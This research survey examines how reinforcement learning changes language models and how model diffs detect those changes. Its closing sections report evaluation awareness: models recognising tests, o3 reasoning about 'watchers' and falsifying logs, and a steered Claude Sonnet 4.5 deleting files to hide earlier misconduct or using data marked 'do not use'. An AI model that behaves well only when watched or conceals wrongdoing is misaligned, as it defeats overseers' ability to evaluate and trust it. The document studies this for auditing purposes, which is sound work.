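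The pretrained model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as reducing "bae" to "a" in one step, and reused them on new problems. The model first became better at single steps, and shortcuts that combined two steps overtook them only after about 12,500 training iterations. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model on its own successful answers, it also tried many shortcuts, but most of them were invalid.

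The main result also held when Qwen3-4B was trained to simplify logic circuits. Supervised fine-tuning first taught the model to remove one component at a time. Reinforcement learning then produced shortcuts that also worked with new variable names. It also produced one type of shortcut that training had never required.

With a higher token limit, the pretrained model might have solved the hard problems by single steps, so the result does not show that it was wholly unable to solve them. But a shortcut makes the network do in one written step what previously took several, which changes what it computes and is more than choosing between complete strategies. The shortcuts still depended on pretraining, and never reliably appeared when it contained few sequences of consecutive reductions.

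Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that models developed no new strategies for their arithmetic puzzles. Models that had learned only forward or only backward reasoning barely improved on puzzles suited to the other direction. But the experiments did not reward shorter solutions or new strategies, and training lasted only 500 to 1,000 steps. The two studies may therefore describe different conditions rather than contradict each other.

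Results on combining skills are similarly mixed. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models then handled more numbers and unfamiliar arrangements of operations, though some arrangements remained difficult. In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills rarely enabled models to combine them, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) offers a partial explanation: training on separate skills may not be enough for models to combine them, whereas training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. Reinforcement learning seems more likely to build something new when the rewarded tasks require it and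 the model already has the component skills.

If a model has only learned to choose better when to use an existing mechanism, its features may be the same as before, so a diff needs to compare the models at the points where they make that choice. If the model has learned a shortcut, it might have a new latent for it, but that latent would probably be active only on text where the shortcut appears. The base model almost never writes such text, so the comparison data would need to include the tuned model's own answers. The shortcut could also be a new combination of old features, each with a score of 0.5.

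Training can also put existing components to new use. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that GRPO repeatedly recruits attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, for reasoning and then drops them. It ends with a small set of heads that overlaps little with the set supervised fine-tuning produces. Comparing features at one layer may not show which heads the model uses for reasoning.

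Abdulsalam and colleagues examined the steps their models wrote, not the models' activations. Fitting a crosscoder to those models would be an informative test because the researchers know which shortcuts reinforcement learning added and when each appeared during training.

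## Changes spread across many components

Training can also change a model through hundreds of small shifts. They can all fall below the cut-off of a ranked list even if their combined effect is large.

Suppose training shifts 400 orthogonal features by 0.05 each. The activation moves a total distance of √(400 × 0.05²) = 1.0. Suppose a later layer reads the sum of the 400 features divided by √400, or 20. This value rises by 400 × 0.05 / 20 = 1.0. If training had instead shifted one feature by 1.0, a layer reading that feature would have received the same signal. But a diff that reports only shifts above 0.2 would list the single shift of 1.0 and none of the 400 shifts of 0.05.

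As with rare decisions, the shifts are easy to detect but too small to reach the top of the list, so more text would not help. Steering tests could also mislead. The 50 highest-ranked features account for only an eighth of the effect, so a researcher who steered with them might conclude that they hardly matter.

Whether a change counts as diffuse depends on the features used to describe it. The 400 shifts amount to a single shift of 1.0 along the direction of their sum. A dictionary fitted to the base model may have no latent for that direction, but an SAE trained on the difference between the models could learn one if the 400 features always shift together. If they shift on different tokens, no single latent can represent the change. In a crosscoder, a feature that strengthens from 1 to 1.05 scores about 0.51, so a diffuse change would fall in the cluster around 0.5 that Shi and colleagues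 found after reinforcement learning.

### How far activations move

Reinforcement learning can leave a model's activations almost unchanged. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether a classifier trained on a base model's activations still works on models trained from it. A preliminary run included four checkpoints trained from their base models by reinforcement learning alone. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, their activations had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models (an angle of about 1 degree). For distilled models, the mean was between 0.79 and 0.96 (about 38 and 16 degrees, respectively).

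Tsatsos warns against generalizing from these checkpoints to reinforcement learning as a whole. The main study left them out because they had barely changed, so they could not show whether a classifier still works after a model changes. All four came from one training project, SimpleRL-Zoo, and the records of the run are incomplete. The measurement also covered only the last eight tokens of each prompt, before the model had written anything, although the training rewarded answers to mathematics problems.

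An important change can still leave the cosine this high. If an activation has length 50, a perpendicular shift of 1.0, the size of the whole shift in the illustration, lowers the cosine only to 0.9998. A model that changes little on some prompts can also behave very differently on others. For example, the SimpleRL version of Qwen2.5-32B in *Sparse but Critical* was much better at competition problems than its base model.

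Two other papers compare the overall arrangement of activations, meaning how similar a model's activations for different texts are to one another. *RL's Razor* (2025) measured this on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the training task. On a scale where 1 means an identical arrangement, similarity to the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning diverged substantially. *PRISM* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning largely preserved the arrangement left by the previous training stage.

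*PRISM* compares two models using linear centred kernel alignment, which first subtracts each model's average activation. If the 400 features in the illustration shifted by the same amount on every text, this subtraction would remove the shift and the models would get a perfect similarity score. *PRISM* also averages activations over all the tokens in a text, which dilutes any change confined to a few of them. Comparing the two models' average activations directly would detect the constant shift, but not shifts that cancel across tokens.

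### How many weights change

Researchers can also look for a diffuse change in a model's weights, which they can compare without using any text. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 6 to 15 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Their use of "reinforcement learning" includes methods such as DPO that learn from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 per cent of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps.

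These percentages depend heavily on what counts as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues treated a weight as unchanged if it moved by 0.00001 or less. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with their magnitude. For weights near 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012, so any change exceeds the tolerance. For weights near 0.0005, it is about 0.000004, so a weight can move by two steps and still count as unchanged.

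*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with the weight, which in effect tests whether the stored numbers are identical. By this measure, reinforcement learning left between 36 and 92 per cent of weights unchanged, still far more than the 0.6 to 19 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. The paper reports that 54 per cent of weights were unchanged in DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, while *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used the fixed tolerance, reports 77 per cent for the same model. Results for the two kinds of training can also overlap. In *Sparsity Curse*, supervised fine-tuning left 60 per cent of one model's weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left only 47 per cent unchanged in another.

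Much of the remaining sparsity comes from rounding. During training, the software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, and a stored weight changes only when its precise copy crosses into the next rounding interval. With Adam, the usual optimiser, one step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate or less. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.02 that starts in the middle of its interval needs about 20 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies small learning rates and large weights as the main reasons updates disappear this way. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

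The optimiser also affects how many weights change. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports much sparser updates from plain gradient descent than from Adam, which enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients. The count of changed weights therefore reflects number formats and training settings as much as what the model learned.

### Sparse in weights, spread over layers

A very sparse update can still affect almost every part of the network. *AuroraRL* (2026) found that a single reinforcement learning update changed only 1.12 per cent of the parameters in Qwen3-4B, but the changed parameters were spread across almost every weight matrix. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similarly even spread over entire training runs, except in the normalisation layers, which hardly changed.

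Sparse changes to weights can produce dense changes in activations because each output of a matrix combines many weights:

y_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j

Changing a random 5 per cent of the weights in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix alters about 205 weights in each row. All 4,096 outputs can then shift slightly, and these shifts carry into later layers.

The positions of real updates are not entirely random. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, the positions of the changed weights overlapped by 55 to 60 per cent, compared with 37 to 47 per cent expected by chance, and formed visible stripes along certain rows and columns. The updates tended to fall on small weights rather than on those that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions. Rounding also makes small weights more likely to change,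 since a smaller update is enough to alter them.

The researchers then rotated or rearranged the weights of some layers without changing the model's function. In those layers, the overlap between the positions of the changed weights and those from an ordinary run fell to chance. These positions therefore depend partly on how the network happens to express a computation, and a list of them reveals little about which computation changed.

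Independent runs can also change the same positions in different ways. Wu and colleagues compared the updates of two models trained with reinforcement learning and found them nearly orthogonal at each layer. The runs may have found different solutions, or they may have shared a small useful component while the rest of their changes were unrelated. If a tenth of each update's squared length lay along a common direction and the rest was unrelated, their cosine similarity would be only 0.1.

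The size of an update is a poor guide to its importance. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) transferred updates from reinforcement learning into a base model one block of layers at a time. Updates to the middle layers improved reasoning most, while those to the bottom and top layers, which were also large, helped less.

### Changes in the connections between components

A single-layer dictionary describes the activation at one depth, which sums the contributions of all earlier attention blocks and MLPs. If training makes one of these blocks contribute 0.3 more along a direction and another contribute 0.3 less, the total stays the same. A diff at that layer shows no change, although the model now computes the activation differently.

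To study such connections, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, treated each attention block and MLP as a node in a graph. An edge runs from the output O of one component to the input H of a later one. The researchers estimated how much removing the edge would change the model's loss L, a measure of its prediction error:

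importance = −⟨∇_H L, O⟩

The gradient ∇_H L measures how sensitive the loss is to that input. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every edge, whereas removing the edges one at a time takes a separate run for each.

They applied the method to four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, using mathematics problems that both models in a pair had answered correctly. Average edge strength generally rose after online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it has just written. For a Mistral model on the MATH problems, it rose by 13 per cent over roughly the first half of an answer. The kurtosis of the edge strengths, which is high when a few edges are much stronger than the rest, fell from 285 to 220. So the computation used more pathways and depended less on a few dominant ones. The other two online pairs mostly showed the same pattern, with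 some exceptions when the researchers used only a short piece of the answer. The fourth pair, trained with DPO, showed weak or inconsistent changes in edge strength.

An edge's importance is the signal O multiplied by a later component's sensitivity to it, so if that sensitivity doubles, the score doubles even when O is unchanged. Comparing O between the models would show no difference. This makes the method useful for finding changes that activation comparison misses, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues ran each model on its own answers, so some of the difference may come from the text. Running both models on identical text would separate the effect of the text from changes in the model. The study covers only mathematics.

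Weight updates give another reason to look at connections. In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examined models tuned by supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a related method, though not by RLVR. About twice as much of the squared size of the updates to the query and key matrices, which determine which tokens the model attends to, lay in the 50 directions along which incoming activations vary most as would be expected by chance. Updates to the matrices that write results back were close to random relative to the directions that most affect the model's predictions. The same pattern appeared late in ordinary pretraining, so it is not specific to alignment training. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, twice the chance level is still only 2.4 per cent of the update's squared size, so nearly all of the change lies outside those 50 directions.

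### Changes in when a prediction settles

Training can also alter the depth at which a model reaches its prediction. Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, compared six pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. By decoding the activation at each layer l into a next-token distribution p_l, Zhou measured how far it was from the same model's final distribution p_L:

convergence gap = KL(p_l ‖ p_L)

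The tuned models stayed further from their final predictions until later in the network, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Confidence could have explained this, so Zhou matched tokens on the confidence and entropy of the final prediction. A gap of 0.43 nats remained (95 per cent interval 0.36 to 0.49).

A diff at a single layer can easily miss such a delay. Suppose the base model reaches an answer at layer 20 and the tuned model reaches it at layer 26, and both use the same feature to represent it. At layer 13 the feature is inactive in both models, and at layer 30 it is active in both. Only a diff at a layer between 20 and 26 would show a difference, and there the tuned model would seem to use the feature less.

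Zhou swapped MLPs between the models to find where the delay arises, using overlapping windows that each covered about 40 per cent of the network's depth. The table gives the average change in the convergence gap (in nats) over the last fifth of the layers for five of the pairs.

| Intervention | Early MLPs | Middle MLPs | Late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned MLPs in the pretrained model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
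| Pretrained MLPs in the tuned model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

Late MLPs had the largest effect in both directions. Random disturbances of the same size in late layers changed the gap by only 0.003 nats, so the effect depends on what those MLPs learned. The exact location of the effect is less certain, because in a follow-up that varied the window, the effect of putting late tuned MLPs into the pretrained model fell to 0.07 nats, with a confidence interval that included zero.

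The delay also depends on format. When both models processed identical continuations, the gap was 1.18 nats with the tuned model's chat template and 0.55 without it. A diff that strips the template to make the inputs match would capture only about half of the effect. The six tuned models were post-trained in different ways, so the study does not establish whether reinforcement learning alone delays predictions.

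### Whether a few directions carry the effect

An update that touches every layer might still act through a small number of directions. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, give the best-known evidence for this. They took the update to each weight matrix, ΔW, and split it into separate directions by singular value decomposition:

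ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each term responds to one input direction, v_i, and writes to one output direction, u_i, with strength σ_i. The researchers kept only the strongest term in each matrix, rescaled it to the size of the whole update and added it to the base model. Across the reinforcement-learned models they tested, the resulting models averaged 99 per cent of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning problems. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation needed many more terms. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) also reports that reconstructions from a single direction closely match the trained models on MATH.

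This is compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that the updates had over 99 per cent of the maximum possible rank. Rank counts every direction with a non-zero strength, however weak, so a high-rank update can still have one direction that matters far more than the rest. For example, an update with one direction of strength 10 and 999 directions of strength 0.5 has a rank of 1,000. It takes 931 directions to capture 95 per cent of the update's squared size, even though the first is 20 times as strong as any other.

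Rescaling weakens the evidence considerably. If the strongest term holds 4 per cent of an update's squared size, it must be multiplied by five to match the size of the whole update. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* that without rescaling this term would be too small to have an effect. The experiment shows that one amplified direction per matrix is enough to reproduce the reasoning gains, but not that the trained model relies on that direction alone at its original strength. Cai and colleagues found that several other strong directions also improved reasoning when used individually.

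"One direction" also means one direction per matrix, so a model with 80 layers and seven matrices per layer would have 560 directions, each of which could affect many features.

The discarded weaker directions seem to matter outside mathematics. Ye and colleagues made the same reduction in five models and tested them on safety, general knowledge and following instructions. In four of the five, most scores fell. Qwen2.5-7B-R1, for example, dropped from 77.4 to 73.2 on SafetyBench. They conclude that the weaker directions preserve abilities other than reasoning. But amplification could explain part of the loss. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which appears to be the starting model, scored 78.3 without any update. If it is the starting model, the amplified direction lowered the score, and the weaker directions in the full update may have offset this. Applying the strongest direction at its original size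 would show whether amplification contributed to the loss.

The fifth model improved on safety and general knowledge but got worse at following instructions. Supervised fine-tuning had also contributed to its update.

Further evidence comes from training very few parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with only 13 trained parameters to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76 to 91 per cent on school mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 parameters reached 83 per cent. Across six sets of mathematics problems, training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion, and training 196 produced 87 per cent of it.

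But a change with few adjustable numbers can still be spread across many components. In this method, each number controls the strength of a fixed random change, and many matrices can share the same number, so increasing one number can alter every layer and shift hundreds of features at once. An auditor who compared activations feature by feature could find only small differences, even though someone who knew the 13 numbers could describe the update compactly.

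Experiments with steering vectors give mixed evidence on whether training changes are spread across many components. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports that in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a trained vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap to full training. It worked largely by making the model begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's gain, so part of an apparently broad improvement came from one token. But when the model sampled its answers, no single-layer vector matched a set of vectors trained at all layers.

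The number of directions an update spans may also vary within one model. In robot-control models, *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 6 to 30 directions accounted for 95 per cent of the update in one type of module, while the updates to attention and MLPs remained high-rank. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that updates were concentrated in fewer directions in the middle-to-late layers of models that process images and text.

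### Telling the cases apart

Researchers could test whether a change acts through few directions by running both models on the same tokens and subtracting the base model's activations from the tuned model's. A singular value decomposition of these differences, without first subtracting their average, gives the directions along which the models differ most. Researchers could then add to the base model's activations only the part of the difference that lies along the strongest direction, then the strongest two, and so on, and measure how much of the tuned model's behaviour this reproduces. Repeating the test with individual latents from a dictionary would show whether the dictionary describes the change well.

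The table illustrates three cases that these two tests would distinguish, assuming that effects add up and that later layers respond equally to each shift.

| Change | Effect restored by the top latent | Effect restored by the top difference direction |
|---|---|---|
| One feature shifts by 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 400 features shift together by 0.05 | 0.25% | 100% |
| 400 features shift separately, on different tokens | 0.25% | About 0.25% |

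In the second case, a ranked list of latents doesn't reveal the change, but a simple comparison of activations does. In the third, no short list of directions would explain the change, so researchers would have to compare larger parts of the network, for instance by swapping whole blocks of layers between the models.

The added differences must keep their original size, unlike the rescaled updates of Cai and colleagues, and random directions of equal size should serve as a control. The test also has to run at several depths, since one layer may not contain the whole change. It should cover more than the rewarded task, because one direction could restore nearly all of a model's gain in mathematics while missing a change in how the model handles unsafe requests, which may be the change an auditor most needs to find.

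## Awareness of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. If training strengthens it, a model's behavior can improve in safety tests without improving in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

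In the best-documented case, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a diff of the model's internals found a change in its awareness of being tested. That success depended on choices that researchers do not make in many diffs.

### Why the change is hard to see

Evaluation awareness appears mainly on text that resembles a test. If such text is only a small part of the comparison data, averaging over all the data dilutes the change, as it does with rare decisions.

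Adding test prompts helps only if the model recognises them as tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, which examines open-weight models in scenarios that tempt them to misbehave, reports that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario looked. Awareness disappeared, even in capable models, without instructions that encouraged the model to reflect on its own thinking. Two sets of test prompts that look equally suitable could therefore produce different diffs.

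Researchers could search a model's text for mentions of a test, but awareness can affect behaviour without appearing in the text. The same survey found almost no verbalised awareness in most of its models. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use Python type hints (optional notes in code about the kind of data a variable holds) more often in test-like contexts than in deployment-like ones. They then resampled one model's reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. A gap of 7.0 per cent in the use of type hints remained, and in a smaller model the remaining gap was 65.3 per cent. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models to behave this way, the experiment shows that such a gap can remain when no mention of a test is detected, but not how common this is.

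Heidari and colleagues tested whether a model's activations predict when it will mention a test. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a real user or an evaluator, and averaged the difference in activations to get a direction at each layer. In six open-weight models, a random benchmark question scored as more test-like on this direction than a random user request over 70 per cent of the time at the best layer. But these scores barely predicted which prompts would lead the model to mention a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was lower than the baseline from random directions.

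That correlation is a little less discouraging than it looks, because at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses contained no hint of awareness of being tested. When only 6 per cent of responses differ from the rest, even a perfect predictor would have a rank correlation of only about 0.4.

A model can also recognize an evaluation without having a dedicated feature for "this is an evaluation". Pretraining text contains plenty of fiction, fraud, placeholder text and discussion of AI safety, so a base model probably has features for all of them. Training can produce awareness of being tested by making these features more active when a prompt presents a temptation. This would reweight or re-gate existing features, and in a crosscoder the latents involved could keep a relative decoder norm near 0.5. Their labels would also look harmless, because "fictional content" fits both a novel and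 a staged blackmail scenario.

### How awareness grows during training

OLMo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) used these checkpoints to find out when awareness of being tested appears. They ran the same 444 safety prompts eight times on each checkpoint. The prompts included harmful requests, attempts to talk the model out of its safeguards, and requests to do harmful work as an agent. Another language model judged whether the reasoning before each answer explicitly mentioned that this might be a test.

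At the end of pretraining, the model mentioned a test in about 1.2 per cent of its reasoning. The rate was much higher in supervised fine-tuning, though it declined slightly during that stage. It fell sharply after preference tuning with DPO, then rose by a factor of about 1.5 on average between steps 50 and 2,300 of RLVR. On Fortress, the prompt set with the most realistic detail, the rate was lowest but grew fastest, by a factor of 2 to 2.5. The increase was uneven, but the ups and downs mostly coincided across the five prompt sets, which suggests that one general tendency was changing.

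The training data explain part of this pattern. Bharadwaj and Kirk compared the answers to 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the fine-tuning and the preference data. DeepSeek-R1 had written the fine-tuning answers, and 21 per cent of them mentioned a test, so OLMo could have learned this by imitation. In the preference data, 8 per cent of the preferred answers and 1.6 per cent of the rejected ones mentioned a test. DPO favours whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, so on these figures it should have increased awareness. The researchers suggest that awareness fell because most preferred answers didn't mention a test, and 8 per cent is well below the 21 per cent in the fine-tuning data.

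They could not do the same for RLVR, because the developers had not released the model's attempts from that stage. But other evidence also points to RLVR. OLMo 3.1 had the same earlier training as OLMo 3 but about three more weeks of RLVR. The interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute had found that OLMo 3.1 verbalised awareness almost twice as often as OLMo 3.

Bharadwaj and Kirk also found that refusals of harmful requests were 3 to 18 percentage points more common in responses that mentioned a test than in other responses. Some of this gap could arise because the prompts that look most like tests are also the easiest to refuse, so they compared responses to the same Fortress question. In these comparisons, the gap tended to grow during RLVR, but the results varied a lot between checkpoints.

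All these measurements are based on what the model wrote. Nobody appears to have published an SAE or crosscoder diff of the OLMo 3 checkpoints that looks for evaluation awareness. (Savianto used a crosscoder to compare checkpoints of the older OLMo 2 1B, but studied reasoning.) Heidari and colleagues came closest by applying their test direction to four checkpoints of OLMo 3 in each of two sizes. They also measured how often each checkpoint's text showed any sign of awareness, using three responses to each of 1,000 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty under pressure.

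| Checkpoint | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The smaller model shows the drop after DPO that Bharadwaj and Kirk found. The larger one does not, and its change from 3.4 to 3.8 per cent is small enough to be chance. The two studies used different prompts and judge instructions, so the effect of preference tuning may depend on the kind of request. In the larger model, both studies found a clear increase after DPO.

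The internal results suggest why a search for new features could miss this increase. The test direction already separated benchmark questions from user requests in the base models. Supervised fine-tuning rotated it, with a cosine similarity between the old and new directions of 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. It barely changed afterward, with a similarity of at least 0.998 between any two later checkpoints. Yet the larger model's text showed awareness of being tested almost twice as often at the end of training as after supervised fine-tuning. A crosscoder comparing those two checkpoints would probably represent the direction with a shared latent.

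Heidari and colleagues scaled every direction to length 1, so this comparison cannot show whether the signal became stronger. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding the direction to the activations increased verbalised awareness more at later checkpoints. The later layers may have become more responsive to it, much as fine-tuning made a model act on an existing backtracking direction. In the larger model, however, the base version responded most, and the final version responded more than the two in between.

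OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that awareness also grew in the company's o3 model during a period of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training and included no alignment tests. The share of responses to alignment tests in which the model recognised that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The share stayed at zero on tests of difficult engineering work, so the model had not simply come to see every task as an alignment test.

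"Metagaming", a broader category that covers any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario, also increased on both alignment and engineering tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in a test that gave the model a chance to falsify logs, metagaming increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. The incentive in the prompt mattered more. Awareness grew over training when the model was told that a high score would block its deployment, but not when it was told that a low score would.

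In some of this reasoning, the model increasingly wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" to mean whatever was overseeing or grading it. OpenAI's researchers noticed this only through extensive manual review. An automatic labeller might well mislabel a latent for "scoreboard" in a diff as a feature for sport.

Between the end of this period and the released o3, metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI has not yet determined which, but comparing the two versions' activations on the same prompts might help. If latents related to graders and oversight were as active as before, the second explanation would become more likely.

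The evaluation group Apollo Research tested whether a model behaves differently when its written reasoning mentions being evaluated. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the results. Removing evaluation-aware passages from the model's reasoning made covert misbehaviour more common, and inserting such passages from other transcripts made it less common. Neither change had a complete effect. One explanation the speaker offers is that deleting the visible reasoning does not remove whatever is going on inside the model.

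### The diff of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a diff that did detect growing awareness. Researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot and checked that it worked about as well on other snapshots. They then compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model, so the diff covers only what changed after that early snapshot.

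The researchers ran both versions on eight sets of text. Four tested for misconduct with synthetic honeypots (invented situations that give an AI agent a motive and an opportunity to do harm) and scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and financial crime. The other four contained questions about the model's opinions, a test of sycophancy (excessive agreement with users), random pretraining documents and generic chat questions. For each set, the researchers ranked the latents by how much their average activation per token had changed.

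Four latents stood out on the misconduct tests. The table gives their rank among the latents that increased most, and a dash means the latent was outside the top ten.

| Latent | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

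All four represent ordinary concepts. The first responds to false statements and invented terms, and promotes words such as "fraud". The second responds to boilerplate and nonsense, and promotes "lorem", the first word of standard placeholder text. The third responds to discussions of AI safety and to websites such as LessWrong.

Latents changed very little on pretraining documents. Some changed a lot on chat questions, but these mostly represented formatting, such as the colon after "Human". If the researchers had used only those two datasets, they would have missed the change, even with the same SAE and ranking.

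The ranking also mattered because it compared how active each latent was in the two snapshots. A reweighted latent could therefore reach the top, whereas a ranking by relative decoder norm would probably have left it among the shared latents. Averaging over tokens did little harm because the latents were active on many tokens of these contrived scenarios, not just at a few decision points.

For the honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about a test could not have activated the latents. For the other misconduct tests, they also measured activations on the model's responses, so such remarks may account for some of the increase there.

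Recognising the change still took judgement. The ten latents that increased most on honeypots also included ones for JSON field names, JavaScript code and fragments of words, and none of the ten labels mentioned evaluation. The researchers had written the labels for the four notable latents themselves. They also knew that the model mentioned tests more often as training progressed. Without that knowledge, an auditor might have taken the top latent as a sign that the model had become better at spotting fraud. Anthropic also had honeypots that closely resembled scenarios from the model's own training, which an outside auditor would not normally have.

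Increased activation does not show that the model became better at recognising tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise tests when asked was not especially high compared with earlier models. Anthropic suggests that the ability may have existed near the start of post-training and become more prominent with further training, in which case the diff detected greater emphasis on an existing ability.

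The diff also produced evidence of improvement unrelated to test awareness. On the misconduct tests, a latent for mystical and often harmful AI personas became less active, as did one for jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. A separate technique that exaggerates the differences between two models' predictions also made the model mention tests more often.

### Testing whether the latents matter

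To test whether the latents affected behaviour, the researchers inhibited 14 directions, one at a time, while running the model on 100 honeypot prompts. Ten were latents: the four in the table and six others for concepts such as fantasy, illusions and living in a simulation. They computed the remaining four from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and another describing a real one.

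Without steering, the model mentioned a test in over 80 per cent of its responses and never took a misaligned action. Inhibiting any of the 14 directions made these mentions significantly less common. For some directions, it also led to misaligned actions in at most 8 or 9 per cent of cases. Inhibiting ten random latents at the same strength reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions.

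If each random latent was tested on all 100 prompts, the control amounts to 1,000 responses without a misaligned action. Chance then can't plausibly explain eight or nine misaligned actions in 100 responses, but it could explain one, because a single misaligned action placed at random among all 1,100 responses would fall in a given 100 about 9 per cent of the time. The control also doesn't cover the four directions from prompt pairs. These had different lengths, so steering strength may account for some of their effect.

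In one honeypot, steering made the model delete files that would have exposed its earlier misconduct. Without steering, the model refused and didn't mention a test. This suggests that unverbalised awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal. But the steered model didn't discuss the deletion in its reasoning, which is unusual when a model misbehaves in these scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have impaired the model's thinking.

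The effect of inhibition varied between tests. On 50 research sabotage prompts, the unsteered model mentioned a test every time, and inhibition produced at most a few misaligned actions. It produced none on the financial crime test. The early snapshot was more sensitive to inhibition. In some conditions, it took misaligned actions on honeypots more often than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4 (about 11 per cent), which the final Sonnet 4.5 never did. Awareness therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the improvement during training.

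The researchers also steered the model in 50 longer audits, in which another AI model plays the user and controls the environment. Inhibiting the "fake or suspicious content" latent increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. In one audit, the steered model trained a content filter on user data marked "do not use", while noting that this broke the rules. The unsteered model refused to use the data. In most of the new misbehaviour, the model went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing harmful goals unprompted.

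Steering tests what happens when researchers force a latent's activation down, which may differ from the latent's role in normal use. To study that role, the researchers sampled ten responses to each honeypot prompt from the early snapshot, because the final model mentioned tests so often that too few responses didn't. The activations of the four latents modestly helped identify responses that mentioned a test. Among the other responses, the activations predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance. Predictions from the prompt alone were weaker still.

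The design of this last test limits how well the latents could predict misaligned responses. All ten responses to a prompt follow the same text, so a latent measured on the prompt has the same value for each. It can help predict which prompts are riskier but not which of the ten responses will be misaligned. Even so, the results suggest that these latents explain only a small part of the variation in behaviour. An auditor could not use them to judge whether a particular good response depended on awareness of being tested.

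### A change is not a level

Subtracting one checkpoint from another does not reveal how aware the final model is of being tested. Suppose the average activation of an awareness-related latent rises from 0.1 early in one model's training to 0.6 at the end, but stays at 0.6 throughout another model's training. A diff would list the latent only for the first model, even though both end at the same level.

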